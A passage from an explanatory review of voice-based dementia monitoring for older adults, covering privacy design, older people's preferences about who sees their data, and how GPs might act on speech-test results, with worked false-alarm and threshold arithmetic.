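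**Local processing** keeps recordings out of a company's cloud. Elektronik Medical reports that Brain Health would process data mainly on the user's own devices, so some data may still be processed elsewhere. An alert to a caregiver also has to leave the device.

"Local" can also mean on a hospital's computers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LSEAD*, describe a system that transcribes speech and analyses the text with Zephyr-7B, an open language model that a clinic can run itself. They tested it on descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, not on speech at home. The model has about seven billion parameters, which take up roughly 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, while Samsung's newest watches have two gigabytes of working memory. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would need 3.5 gigabytes, so a phone or home computer would have to run it. Smaller speech recognisers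 fit more easily, but they make more mistakes with people who have dementia.

Keeping data inside the clinic removes the risk of sending speech to an outside company, and Wang and colleagues argue that it inherently preserves privacy. But privacy also depends on which staff may read the transcripts, how long the clinic keeps them and whether the patient agreed to the analysis.

Keeping measurements and deleting the audio would prevent anyone from replaying a private conversation. A count of pauses per minute reveals little, but the hundreds of numbers that a program such as HuBERT produces are more sensitive because they can retain enough of a person's voice to help identify them.

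However, deleting recordings makes the monitoring results harder to check. If the company updates its speech recogniser, nobody can run the old recordings through the new version to see whether Janice or the software changed. Without the audio, her lawyer couldn't check who was speaking, and Maggie would never have heard the yelling. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio from one short weekly task, which Janice knows about and does alone, and delete everything else immediately.

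Speaker recognition can keep most of other people's speech out of Janice's record. Suppose she gives 200 commands a month and her care worker gives 100. Without speaker recognition, a third of the commands in the record would be the worker's. If the system wrongly rejected 5% of Janice's commands and wrongly accepted 5% of the worker's, the record would contain 190 of hers and five of the worker's, so the worker's share would be less than 3%.

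But the device has to pick up the worker's voice before it can reject it, so this is a better solution for attribution than for privacy. It also requires a stored profile of Janice's voice. If illness makes her voice quieter or less clear, the software may start rejecting her commands on her worst days, when monitoring is most needed. Voice recognition can also conflict with privacy settings. Amazon has warned that the feature may not work for customers who choose not to save recordings.

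**A visible indicator**, one of Simon and colleagues' main proposals, would remind users and bystanders that monitoring is taking place. An Echo already shows a blue light when it responds to a command, but a visitor can't tell from it whether the device is setting a timer or assessing someone's memory. Memory analysis needs its own signal, perhaps a short label on a screen. People stop noticing a light that is always on, so the device should collect speech for analysis only at certain times. A physical switch would also let a visitor turn off the microphone without learning a command.

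Renewed consent comes closest to addressing Janice's changing capacity. Simon and colleagues suggest that the device regularly ask whether the user wants to turn monitoring off, and remind her how it might use her data. They also propose separating the device's functions, which is essential because Janice isn't free to refuse memory analysis if refusing also stops the music and the medication reminders.

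Nobody has shown how often the device should ask, or whether people with dementia would understand the question. A monthly reminder may be too rare for someone who forgets within a day, and a daily one would be tiresome. Janice might also say yes just to end the exchange. The company should not feed her answers into its detector, because she would then be taking a memory test each time she made a decision about her privacy.

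If Maggie's mother can no longer explain what the speaker does, the safest default is to pause the speech analysis and leave the other functions running. Maggie could then discuss with her mother, and with someone who doesn't work for the company, whether to restart the analysis.

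## Who older adults want to see their data

In the previous section's invented case, Maggie received the reports on her mother's speech because she had bought the smart speaker. Several research teams have asked older people who they would want to see their data.

The most detailed recent answers come from Cornell Tech in New York. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC, an agent that coaches older people by voice on a tablet. Over three days, 80 people aged 65 to 80 held 473 sessions with it, averaging six minutes each. The first two sessions asked about mood and everyday memory. The others covered memory strategies, physical health, social life and recollections.

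ARC ran on a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. It used a health survey from the first day and summaries of earlier sessions. The system processed audio in memory without storing it, but kept a transcript and a summary of each session.

### Which data, and for whom?

Participants rated how comfortable they would be with seven kinds of data going to three recipients, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). "Clinicians" included psychologists and primary care doctors, and "care partners" included relatives and home aides. The table gives the average ratings.

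| Type of data | Used by ARC | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic information | 5.84 | 5.76 | 6.06 |
| Times of activity | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.06 |
| Data from a wearable device | 5.50 | 5.60 | 5.25 |
| AI-written summaries | 5.58 | 5.50 | 5.06 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 |
| Voice recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Life stories told to ARC | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 |
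| All types | 5.50 | 5.28 | 5.04 |

People were generally slightly more comfortable with ARC using their data to personalise its support than with ARC passing the data to humans (5.50 against an average of 5.16). If individual differences followed a bell curve, about 64% of participants would have favoured the assistant over the humans.

One would also expect a gap in this direction from the set-up, because data shared with a person through ARC reaches both ARC and that person. Participants rated sharing with humans on the second day and use by ARC on the third, so an extra day of getting used to the assistant may also have contributed to the gap.

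Older adults' preferred recipient depended on the type of data. They rated care partners highest for demographic information, probably because a spouse or daughter already knows it. They gave the lowest rating in the table to sharing life stories with clinicians, perhaps because they couldn't see why a doctor would need them.

Voice recordings, which most systems in the earlier sections use, were among the least popular types of data to share. Comfort with giving them to care partners averaged 4.50 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.11. Many people were very comfortable and many were very uncomfortable, so a default setting based on the average would suit few of them.

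Participants may have approved a use of their data that made little difference. Viranda and colleagues compared ARC's replies with participants' health profiles and earlier summaries, and found that the replies matched each person's own information barely more closely than other participants' (a standardised difference of 0.08). People still generally felt that ARC had tailored the conversation to them. The measure would miss changes in tone or pace, but a company that asks for personal data to improve its assistant should be able to show that the data helps.

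### A remark about forgotten tablets

The rating cards in the ARC study draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits the setting it comes from. Under this theory, information can be shared without violating privacy, but a person's consent alone doesn't make every flow appropriate.

The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. Suppose a man tells his voice assistant, "I forgot my blood pressure tablet again this morning." He is both the sender and the person concerned. Using the remark to offer him a reminder fits the reason he spoke. Sending it to his doctor before an appointment could fit too, since the doctor might otherwise raise the dose of a drug the man isn't taking regularly.

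If the assistant immediately messages his daughter without telling him, the same information reaches a different recipient under different conditions. He may then have to explain the tablet to her. An insurer that received the remark could use it against him.

Software can also change the information. It might combine the man's remark with three others and report "possible memory decline", which he never said. Even if he agreed to share what he says about his tablets, he may not agree to share this conclusion.

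Viranda and colleagues asked about personal comfort rather than the shared norms of a setting, which are the concern of contextual integrity. They also didn't ask about sharing data with insurers, government agencies or researchers. Choi (2019), in *In-Home Monitoring and Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults*, interviewed 170 people at senior centres in South Korea and found them more inclined to share home-monitoring data with family and hospitals than with any of those three groups. About one in eight did not want to share it with anyone.

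### Who is behind the assistant?

The ARC cards treat the voice assistant as a recipient. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), who devised the card method, instead class it as a medium, like a telephone. They consider the recipients to be the company that runs the assistant and the developers of any outside apps.

Researchers interviewed five New Yorkers aged 62 to 85 who lived alone and had used an Alexa device with a screen for at least five weeks. None of them connected Amazon's employees with building or monitoring Alexa, and most thought of Amazon as a shop that delivers parcels. One woman, who decorated her device with white stones and said good night to it, told the researchers, "I probably trust her more than I trust a lot of people."

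This makes ARC's rating of 5.50 hard to apply to a commercial product. Viranda and colleagues told participants that only the research team could access their data, and checked that they understood. Someone comfortable with "the assistant" on those terms may feel differently if a company's staff and contractors can see the data. Viranda and colleagues also warn against reading the result as greater trust in AI.

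All five participants in Cuadra and colleagues' study thought it appropriate for their doctor to receive their answers to a health questionnaire the doctor had requested, and none would let an Amazon employee or contractor have them. For the questions they had asked Alexa, four of the five accepted an Amazon employee or contractor as the recipient, and only one, with some hesitation, accepted the doctor.

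Passive monitoring would cross that line by turning ordinary requests for music and weather, which people expect to stay with the company, into health information for a doctor. Five people are too few to establish a norm, but their answers are a reason to ask about this data flow directly before building a product around it.

### "I don't care", until the details

General questions about privacy can make people seem less worried than they are. One of Cuadra's participants said, "Look, I'm at a stage where I don't care." But when she went through the cards, she objected to her doctor learning what time she had filled in a questionnaire. She was thinking of a paper form, which doesn't record the time.

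Details about how data would be used could also make people more willing to share it. One man at first refused to let Amazon know when he used Alexa, but changed his mind when he heard that this might improve the product, as long as he could choose whether to allow it.

The same problem affects an older survey from the Alexa research described earlier, reported in *Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems* (Spangler, Driesse and colleagues, 2021). The 55 respondents were taking part in a study on detecting cognitive decline, and 53% of them had MCI. Most believed that companies used their data with consent (71%) and stored it properly (67%). But 85% thought the data needed a high level of protection, 71% wanted new privacy regulations, and only 43% were comfortable with daily activity monitoring.

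Spangler and colleagues concluded that older adults do not have significant privacy concerns about using voice assistants. That conclusion seems too favorable, because the question closest to home monitoring got the least support. With 55 people surveyed, the true level of support for it could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 56%. The survey is still useful because, unlike the ARC study, it included many people with MCI and took place within research on detecting decline. The published abstract does not compare the answers of participants with MCI to those of unimpaired participants.

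### What parents keep from their children

An older person may want to tell different care partners very different things. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older people on low incomes who reported cognitive decline, each with someone who helped them. They met each pair three times over about three weeks to learn how an AI agent might coordinate care.

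An 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair needed help putting on her trousers each morning because of a catheter. A neighbour usually came, other friends filled in, and the woman left her front door unlocked for them. She kept this from her son, who worked full time and had three children. She wanted to stay independent of him, and he got angry that she didn't call him more often.

Many of the older people told neighbours about needs that they hid from their adult children. They also told each helper only what the job required, so a friend driving someone to an appointment might know the time and place but not the reason. An assistant that sent the same weekly summary to every "care partner" would override these choices.

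Family members kept secrets from older adults too. A 64-year-old man proudly showed the researchers his phone alarms and digital calendar while his wife mouthed "no". She later explained that he often missed essential things and that she quietly dealt with them. She would learn little from a report listing every missed task, but it could take away a role she was working to preserve for him.

Relatives have good reasons to want more information. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that openness helps families coordinate care, and an unlocked front door is dangerous. The homes they visited also had narrow paths between piles of belongings, and people were skipping meals and cancelling medical appointments. Unless someone knows about all of these problems, people may not notice that an older adult is close to being unable to live at home.

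Information can also lead relatives to take control. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which carers of people with dementia responded to sensors and fall detectors by restricting the person's movements and visiting less. It also cites a study of Meals on Wheels clients and their adult children, in which the children viewed passive monitoring more favourably than their parents did. The children greatly underestimated how well their parents could understand the technology, and expected to involve them little in the decision.

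Only one of the ten helpers in Lee's study was an adult child, while five were friends or neighbours. The study therefore includes little of the children's side of these conflicts, and the son might have described the arrangement differently.

Relatives don't always want to see more, either. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a man who had put a camera in his mother's room said he felt uncomfortable seeing her change clothes. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026), covered in the next section, reports that younger caregivers in China worried more about privacy than older people did.

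### How far to trust stated comfort

Viranda and colleagues did not select participants for MCI, and most reported few problems with everyday memory and thinking. Participants joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 89% had already used ChatGPT. The direction of any bias is uncertain. People familiar with technology might be more relaxed about their data, but Choi found that older people with better internet skills were less willing to share.

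The study's analysis also leaves out 17 of the 98 people who enrolled, because they withdrew or did not finish. These 17 would include anyone who stopped because the questions felt intrusive, whose views are especially important here.

Three days is too short to show whether comfort lasts. Boise, Wild and colleagues, in *Willingness of older adults to share data and privacy concerns*, surveyed 119 people in Oregon at the start of a home-sensor study and again a year later. According to *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy*, almost 75% accepted the monitoring in the initial survey, but 60% had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns grew over the year. Participants generally kept accepting the sensors because they wanted to help research, a motive that customers of a commercial service would not have.

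The most important gap in the ARC study is that none of the seven data types was a warning of possible decline. The AI-written summaries mostly covered what people had talked about and what goals they had set. Someone who is happy for a daughter to read that they enjoyed talking about gardening may not want her to read that they asked the same question four times.

A suspected decline could make people more or less willing to share their data. One person might want a doctor to know immediately, while another might hide the result from a son for fear of having to move. Researchers can't ethically test this with a false warning, but they could ask people who are already having their memory assessed to choose recipients beforehand, then let them confirm or change that choice after seeing the result.

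### Sharing controls, and what researchers have tried

The ratings support separate permissions for the assistant, clinicians and care partners, with the option to change them later. Viranda and colleagues propose this; for example, someone could let the assistant use sleep data but keep it out of summaries for care partners. Lee's interviews suggest going further and setting permissions for each person by name, so that a neighbour can learn about the catheter without the son learning too.

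Demand for control seems strong. Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults about technologies that included home audio recording to detect changes in brain health. Of these adults, 201 were worried about their own memory loss. Most participants rated all five control options as very or extremely important, and none was available at the time. But participants rated their comfort before they saw the options, so the survey does not measure how much the controls would increase it.

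Seven types of data and three recipients already require 21 decisions, before adding any conditions or named individuals. Cuadra's participants found a smaller set of choices exhausting, and one said it was "worse than going to school". The cards are therefore better suited to helping designers choose sensible defaults than to use as a settings menu.

A cautious default would let the assistant use a remark within the conversation, send a doctor only what the doctor has requested and the person has approved, and send relatives nothing until the person names them. Voice recordings and life stories would stay private unless the person chose to share them. People could approve a short summary before it is sent. *CareMirror* (2026) suggests a similar approach for carers' own data, because carers also wanted to decide which trends or concerns about their wellbeing reached a clinician.

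Withholding information can reveal what the person wanted to keep private. If a daughter receives a report every Monday and one week the memory section is missing, she will probably guess why. The assistant could avoid this by sending relatives only what the person has chosen to share, on no fixed schedule. A doctor, however, should be told when a record is incomplete, so as not to mistake missing data for good health.

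These settings won't help if a relative can bypass them. Cuadra and colleagues note that Amazon by default saves Alexa requests to the linked account, where anyone with the password can see them. One participant didn't want others to think she was "crazy" because of the questions she asked, but a family member who shared her Amazon account for its delivery benefits could have read them all. The older person needs a separate account, even if a son or daughter sets it up.

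Lee and colleagues suggest that sharing could change as a person declines. At first, the agent would send a small practical task to a neighbour, and later it would send a brief summary to family further away. It is hard to decide when to make that change. If it happens automatically, a false alarm could expose someone's private arrangements. If the family decides, the parent loses control just when they disagree. The older person could set the conditions in advance, for example that her son hears about missed tablets only after three days in a row and only after the assistant has told her. She would still need regular chances to change her mind.

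Most of this remains untested. The Cornell team built an assistant that works without storing audio, but its permissions are only a proposal for future systems, and Lee and colleagues have not yet built an agent. A useful trial would give people with MCI working permissions for several months. Researchers could then choose something a participant had said, such as a remark about a forgotten tablet, ask the participant which people can see it, and compare the answer with the system's records.

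## What doctors would do with the results

Older people in the Cornell study were fairly comfortable with clinicians receiving their data. Clinicians then have to decide what to do with it, often in a short appointment. *Using artificial intelligence (CognoSpeak™) in memory assessments* reports interviews with 18 general practitioners (GPs) in South Yorkshire about how they would use CognoSpeak, the on-screen interviewer from Sheffield.

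None of the GPs had used the system with patients. They watched a six-minute video and each gave an interview of about 50 minutes. The interviewers came from the group developing the system, so some GPs may have softened their criticism, though the paper still reports plenty. The paper mostly attributes opinions to "many", "some" or "a few" GPs, so it shows the range of views but not how common each one is.

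The GPs complained most about the wait after a referral, which can reach two years at NHS memory clinics. One said that some patients die before they get there. According to WebWire's *£80m challenge for faster, better dementia diagnosis launched*, a press release from October 2026, about 60% of people receive a diagnosis within 18 weeks of referral. Dementia Researcher's *BRAINIAC* (2026) reports that the NHS has committed to raising this to 92% by 2029. The government is paying for NHS trials of nine technologies, which include a 15-minute remote cognitive assessment and a home-sensor system from the centre behind the UK call service, but not CognoSpeak.

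### Where GPs would put the test

The GPs disagreed about where CognoSpeak belonged. Some wanted patients to complete it before the first appointment. One described using it alongside blood tests. The GP would take a history, reception staff would show the patient how to use CognoSpeak, the patient would have blood taken, and the GP and patient would meet again to discuss all the results. Others preferred to leave it to the memory clinic, as a check on people GPs had already referred, because general practice already has enough pre-assessments. A few wanted anyone to be able to use it without asking a doctor. Some saw no place for it, and one of these could imagine using it only if it removed the need to see a GP.

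Almost all of the GPs had concerns, especially about extra work. They said that hospitals already pass work to general practice without the money for it. GPs would have to explain a new score, and they would still be responsible for worried patients who fell below the referral threshold. One GP asked where such a person was "meant to go".

The score could also make referral harder. Memory clinics already reject some referrals because the patient is depressed or drinks heavily, and a clinic might treat a reassuring CognoSpeak result as another reason to refuse. One GP, speaking about the existing process, did not want "anything else in the way" of a referral.

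GPs also expected the test to exclude people without a computer, an internet connection or confidence with technology. One wondered how it would distinguish a person with learning difficulties from someone whose memory was failing. These fears are reasonable, since the Sheffield team's software wrongly flagged a third of healthy multilingual speakers. Another GP thought asking a frightened patient to talk to a computer would be "a really hard sell", and worried that people would go from one AI system to the next without meeting anyone.

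### How many alarms would be false?

Whether the test saves work depends largely on who takes it. Suppose that 1,000 older people use an openly available version, 100 of them are impaired, and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. It flags 80 of the impaired people and misses 20. It also flags 180 of the 900 people who are not impaired, so only 31% of the 260 people flagged are impaired. If all 260 book a ten-minute appointment, their GPs will spend about 43 hours on them, including 30 hours with people who are not impaired. Some would have made an appointment anyway, but the other appointments are the extra work the GPs feared.

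Now suppose a memory clinic gives the same test to 100 people whom GPs have already referred, half of them impaired. The test flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. The clinic could halve its queue by seeing only those 50, but it would turn away ten people with impairment. It could avoid this by using the score only to decide whom to see first.

The same arithmetic applies to an individual patient. The table shows how a result from this test should change a GP's estimate of the probability that the patient is impaired.

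| GP's estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

A GP who was 90% sure would probably refer the patient whatever the result. The test is most useful in the middle row, which fits one GP's comment that they felt confident about clear cases but wanted help with borderline ones. However, the table assumes the test is as accurate for borderline patients as for everyone else. Most of the accuracy studies described earlier compared more clearly separated groups, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

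### The objection to a 50% threshold

At the time of the interviews, the developers proposed referring patients when the software estimated the probability of dementia at above 50%. The GPs found this threshold unacceptable, and one said it was "like flipping a coin".

A 50% threshold applies to the probability the software gives each person, not to how often the test is right. If the software gives one person a probability of 52% and another 97%, it may be very informative about the second, whereas a coin toss would give no information about either. There are still two good reasons to object to the threshold.

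One is that it treats an unnecessary referral as exactly as harmful as a missed case of dementia. Let U be the harm of an unnecessary referral, M the harm of missing someone, and p the probability of dementia. Referral is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, which gives:

referral threshold = U / (U + M)

If an unnecessary referral is as harmful as a missed case, the threshold for referral is a 50% chance of dementia. If a missed case is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20%. Under the proposed rule, a patient with a 40% chance of dementia would not be referred, but few GPs would be comfortable sending that patient home.

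The other reason is that the percentage may be wrong for the people a GP sees. It depends partly on how common impairment was in the model's training sample, and exactly half the people in CognoSpeak's 2025 study were impaired. If the developers did not correct for this, a score of 50% would mean only that the person's speech had not changed the odds of impairment. In a group where one person in ten is impaired, someone who scored 50% would have a 10% chance of being impaired, and someone who scored 80% would have a chance of about 31%.

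The Sheffield researchers say they are still working on the cut-off. They suggest combining the test with age, other illnesses, a relative's account and possibly blood tests. This would address the second problem, but someone would still have to decide how many unnecessary referrals are worth one earlier diagnosis. That decision also affects everyone already in the two-year queue.

### Repeating the test

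Several GPs liked the idea of using CognoSpeak to follow people with MCI after a memory clinic discharges them. One suggested repeating it after a year and looking for a drop in the score, which could spare some patients an unnecessary return to the clinic. But a GP would need to know how large a drop matters.

Thompson, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening prior to primary care*, report on a different test, a ten-minute online assessment scored out of 30. Seventeen people took it twice, about two weeks apart on average, and its reliability was 0.81. With the reported standard deviation of 3.2, the formula from the section on automated calls gives a threshold of about four points, below which a fall could easily be chance. Because so few people were tested, the true threshold could be anywhere from about two points to six. A GP who saw a score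 fall from 27 to 25 would therefore have little reason to act on that alone.

Some people would want to repeat a test far more often than once a year. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* reports interviews in China with 24 people aged 60 or over, seven family caregivers and five hospital clinicians. The participants watched a video of AI giving cognitive tests. For people at risk, the clinicians recommended testing every six to 12 months. Some other participants wanted it every three months, every month, every week or even every day. One hoped to improve a future score by practising, which would make the score a less reliable measure of cognitive health.

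Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a test has 95% specificity and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an unimpaired person at least once in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Frequency | Tests in a year | Unimpaired people wrongly flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 2 | 10% |
| Every three months | 4 | 19% |
| Monthly | 12 | 46% |
| Weekly | 52 | 93% |

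For monthly testing to give only 5% of unimpaired people a false positive over a year, each test would need a specificity of about 99.6%. All the speech systems in the earlier sections fall well below that.

Errors are not independent, because someone with a strong accent may trigger the same mistake every time. In the extreme case, monthly tests would wrongly flag the same 5% of people 12 times a year and nobody else. The total number of false alarms would be the same as with independent errors, but they would affect far fewer people.

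A simple way to reduce false alarms is to act only after two positive results in a row. If errors were independent from month to month, this would reduce the share of unimpaired people wrongly flagged during a year of monthly tests from 46% to under 3%. It would not help when false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a broken hearing aid or months of depression, so somebody still has to ask about those.

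### A result now, or advice to see a doctor?

Many of the older people and caregivers in China wanted an answer straight after the test. The clinicians thought the software should never give a diagnosis and should only advise people to see a doctor.

This disagreement is partly about wording. One clinician suggested a message saying that the user may have early signs of cognitive decline and should seek medical advice soon. Many people would take that as bad news, even though it is not a diagnosis. If the software sent it to everyone flagged in the example of 1,000 people, nearly seven in ten recipients would not be impaired. In Britain, some of them could wait months for a specialist to confirm that.

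One woman wanted her score immediately after the test but said that if it was bad, she would rather not know. Software can't satisfy both wishes, because withholding only bad scores would reveal that they were bad. It would have to ask her before the test whether she wanted to know her score.

The people interviewed also disagreed about whom to tell first. Some older people wanted their family to hear first and help them deal with the result, while a son caring for his mother did not want to burden her with it. One clinician said when results are very poor, doctors usually tell patients they did okay and explain the severity to their families. An app that showed patients their scores would make this practice impossible. That may be good for patients who want the truth, but clinics would need to prepare for the conversations that follow.

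Older people and caregivers mostly wanted a short result in plain language. The clinicians wanted separate scores for different mental abilities, a log of the session and even a video, to check whether someone nearby had prompted the patient. In *Health Professionals’ Experience Using an Azure Voice-Bot to Examine Cognitive Impairment (WAY2AGE)*, Moret-Tatay, Radawski and Guariglia (2022) surveyed 30 health workers in Spain, only two of them doctors, after a simulated assessment by voice bot. They valued having the original recording to check the transcript against, but most also wanted automatic analysis.

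A GP may not have time for a video. One GP in South Yorkshire worried that CognoSpeak would add "more information and more steps". The extra detail would better suit a specialist or a GP who doubts a particular result.

### What people said they would do after a speech test

The opinions so far come mostly from people who had watched a video or a demonstration. Vasallo, Linz and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to real use in *A pilot study to assess the effect of integrating an automated speech‐based*. They added a speech test to BrainGuide, an American website for people interested in their brain health, and analysed ten weeks of use.

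Of the 416 people who began the test, 154 finished it (37%). The site gave each of them a score and a risk level based on results from people of similar age and education. It rated 42% as high risk and 32% as medium risk. Of the 50 people who answered a question about whether they would consult a doctor about memory concerns, 31 said yes.

The 31 people who intended to see a doctor were 62% of those who answered, but only 20% of those who finished the test and 7% of those who began it. Such people may have been more willing to answer. Vasallo and colleagues did not report how many doctor's visits took place, and without a comparison group they can't show that the test changed anyone's plans. Some of the 31 may have visited the site because they were already thinking of seeing a doctor.

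The test rated 74% of finishers as medium or high risk, which is also hard to interpret. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would flag that many only if about 90% of the people taking it were impaired. That seems implausible, even if visitors to such a site are probably more worried than average. More likely, the medium category includes many healthy people, or something about taking the test alone at home lowered people's scores. Vasallo and colleagues report no clinical assessments that could settle this.

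The researchers work for UsAgainstAlzheimer's, which runs BrainGuide; ki:elements, which makes the speech test; and Eisai, which sells the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. The abstract does not name a funder. All three organisations have an interest in more people seeking an assessment, so an independent count of visits and diagnoses would be more convincing than stated intentions.

### A report on paper before the appointment

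The closest example of results reaching doctors in time for a visit is a tablet test at UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts. Doerr, Orwig and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assessment of Cognitive Health in Outpatient Primary Care*, asked 150 patients aged 65 or over to arrive an hour before an ordinary appointment. In the test, patients repeat three words played by the tablet, draw a clock, copy another clock, and then recall the three words. This takes about three minutes and was followed by a questionnaire about health and lifestyle.

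Research coordinators printed the report and gave it to the doctor just before the patient's visit. It contained a score from 0 to 5, an interpretation and suggested next steps. The researchers also linked it to that visit in the patient's electronic health record. Each patient received a plan for looking after their brain health, but the doctor decided whether to share the score.

All seven doctors read the results beforehand. This took about two minutes on average, and longer when there was a problem. Six said the results had changed how they managed patients, and all seven wanted to continue. Three described difficulties: one disliked breaking bad news, another lacked time to discuss results, and the third worried about false positives caused by anxiety, other illnesses or language.

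The test classed seven patients as impaired and 40 as borderline. Within 20 days, doctors placed 84 orders that might relate to memory problems. Of these, 75 were blood tests, mainly for thyroid function and vitamin B12, which doctors also order for many other reasons. The other nine were six brain scans and three referrals to neurology. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how many of these orders doctors would have placed anyway.

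Doctors later diagnosed cognitive impairment in four of the seven patients whom the test had classed as impaired and in 16 of the other 143. Referring only those seven, who had the lowest scores, would therefore have missed 16 of the 20 people later diagnosed. Referring the borderline group too would have caught more, but the paper does not report how many of the 16 were in it.

The patients were not typical either. Only 150 of 1,469 eligible people took part, and of those 150, 98% were White and 74% had a college degree. Staff at Linus Health, the company that makes the test, co-wrote an earlier abstract on the project, *Integration of a Digital Cognitive Assessment Tool in a Primary Care Setting* (2025).

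*Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* (Hammers, Schulman and colleagues, 2025) reports on 114 people in Indiana whom the same test had classed as impaired or borderline during routine care. About two months later, 28% of them scored in the normal range (26 or above) on the MoCA. This probably understates the rate of false alarms among everyone flagged, because doctors chose whom to offer a follow-up and patients could decline.

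### When a score alone changed nothing

Better evidence on doctors' behaviour comes from a randomised trial that did not involve speech. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,325 patients aged 65 or over at nine clinics in Indianapolis that serve mainly low-income neighbourhoods. Three clinics provided usual care, and three used an algorithm that searched existing health records for signs of dementia risk. The other three used the algorithm and invited patients to complete a ten-question form about their memory, behaviour and daily functioning.

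If either result was positive, the system sent a message to the doctor's inbox that gave the main reasons and recommended referral to a particular memory centre. Doctors made little use of the alerts at first, so the researchers retrained staff and changed the screen.

| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of dementia or MCI within a year | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
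| Tests or treatment related to diagnosis | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |

The algorithm alone made no reliable difference to diagnosis rates. Adding the questionnaire raised the odds of a diagnosis by 31% compared with usual care, or about 30 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. In earlier work the algorithm had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%, close to the invented test above, so a speech score of similar accuracy might also change little if it were simply sent to doctors.

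Oddly, only 20.7% of patients in the combined group completed the questionnaire. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the algorithm more. This is plausible because a patient's own report of trouble with daily tasks gives a doctor something to ask about. But no clinics used the questionnaire alone, so it may have produced the whole effect without the algorithm. Differences between clinics could also have contributed, since each group had only three, although the researchers found little such variation.

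Among patients in the trial's combined group who did not complete the questionnaire, 24% of those the algorithm flagged received a diagnosis within a year, compared with 11% of the rest. Some of the flagged patients who received no diagnosis may still have had impairment, but many were probably false alarms.

Boustani and colleagues cite two earlier trials that support testing people who already have concerns. In Indiana, offering brief tests to older patients in general did not increase diagnoses (3.4% against 3.1%). In the Bronx, where patients had already reported cognitive concerns, testing more than tripled the odds of follow-up care such as a diagnosis, scan or referral. But none of this shows that earlier diagnosis improved patients' lives. The US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults who have no symptoms.

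### Who has to act on an alert?

A home device can produce an alert at any hour, including when no one at the clinic is available to respond. Most GP practices have no team like the operational staff in Serban and Vaidyanathan's UK call service.

Patients have noticed this problem in other areas of medicine. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, some people feared that busy staff would ignore an alert or respond too late, and one expected to be "left with it for days". An unanswered alert may be worse than none, because the patient assumes that help is coming.

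Someone also has to run the testing. Thompson and colleagues asked patients to take the online test at home one to four weeks before an appointment. Even with reminders, 78.5% completed it, just short of their 80% target, and the researchers concluded that a routine service might need a coordinator. Only five of the about 80 doctors they contacted took part. Those five gave patients a second, tablet-based test themselves because their support staff were overstretched and often left.

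At UMass Memorial, research coordinators did this work. Doerr and colleagues think medical assistants could take it over. That may be true of a three-minute test, but someone would still have to pay for the assistants' time. Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2025) argue in *Reimagining dementia screening* that an existing American billing code supports cognitive screening. That code is for a full assessment and care plan for someone with cognitive impairment, so it may not cover reviewing hundreds of speech scores.

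Mekulu and colleagues, who develop speech tests themselves, drew on more than 180 interviews with clinicians, care-home managers and caregivers. The interviewees consistently wanted new tools to work within existing health records and create no extra paperwork. *A framework for implementation of AI in clinical dementia care* (Vahia, 2025) gives similar priorities from a Massachusetts psychiatric hospital: compatibility with health records and less time spent processing AI data.

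Linking the results to the patient's record lets the doctor see them without another password and check whether the patient's speech slowed in the same week as a new prescription. But relying on online records can exclude people. At the organisation that ran the Indianapolis clinics, only 40% of recent older patients had an active account on the patient website, which may partly explain why so few completed the questionnaire. Clinics could offer the same questionnaire by phone or on paper.

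### What a usable report would contain

Altuna argues that developers should state in advance who a test is for, what threshold it uses, how much its scores vary by chance and what should happen after a result. Most of the systems in the earlier sections produce only a classification, so the doctor has to work out the rest.

A home monitoring report should begin with the trend. An invented patient, Mr Hughes, might record himself four times in March and four times in September. His report might show that his average speaking rate fell from 139 words a minute to 118, and that a change of less than about 16 could be due to chance. It should also list anything that might explain the fall, such as a new phone or a second voice in the recordings. A doctor could read this in well under two minutes, and open the recordings or a transcript if something looked wrong.

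Doctors need to be able to find the uncertainty as easily as the trend. They can judge how seriously to take an alarm from a sentence such as "about three in ten people with this result are impaired", but not from a label such as "medium risk". That figure has to come from people like those the doctor sees. Braun and colleagues set out to ask people with MCI how CognoSpeak should present its results, but their abstract contains no findings yet.

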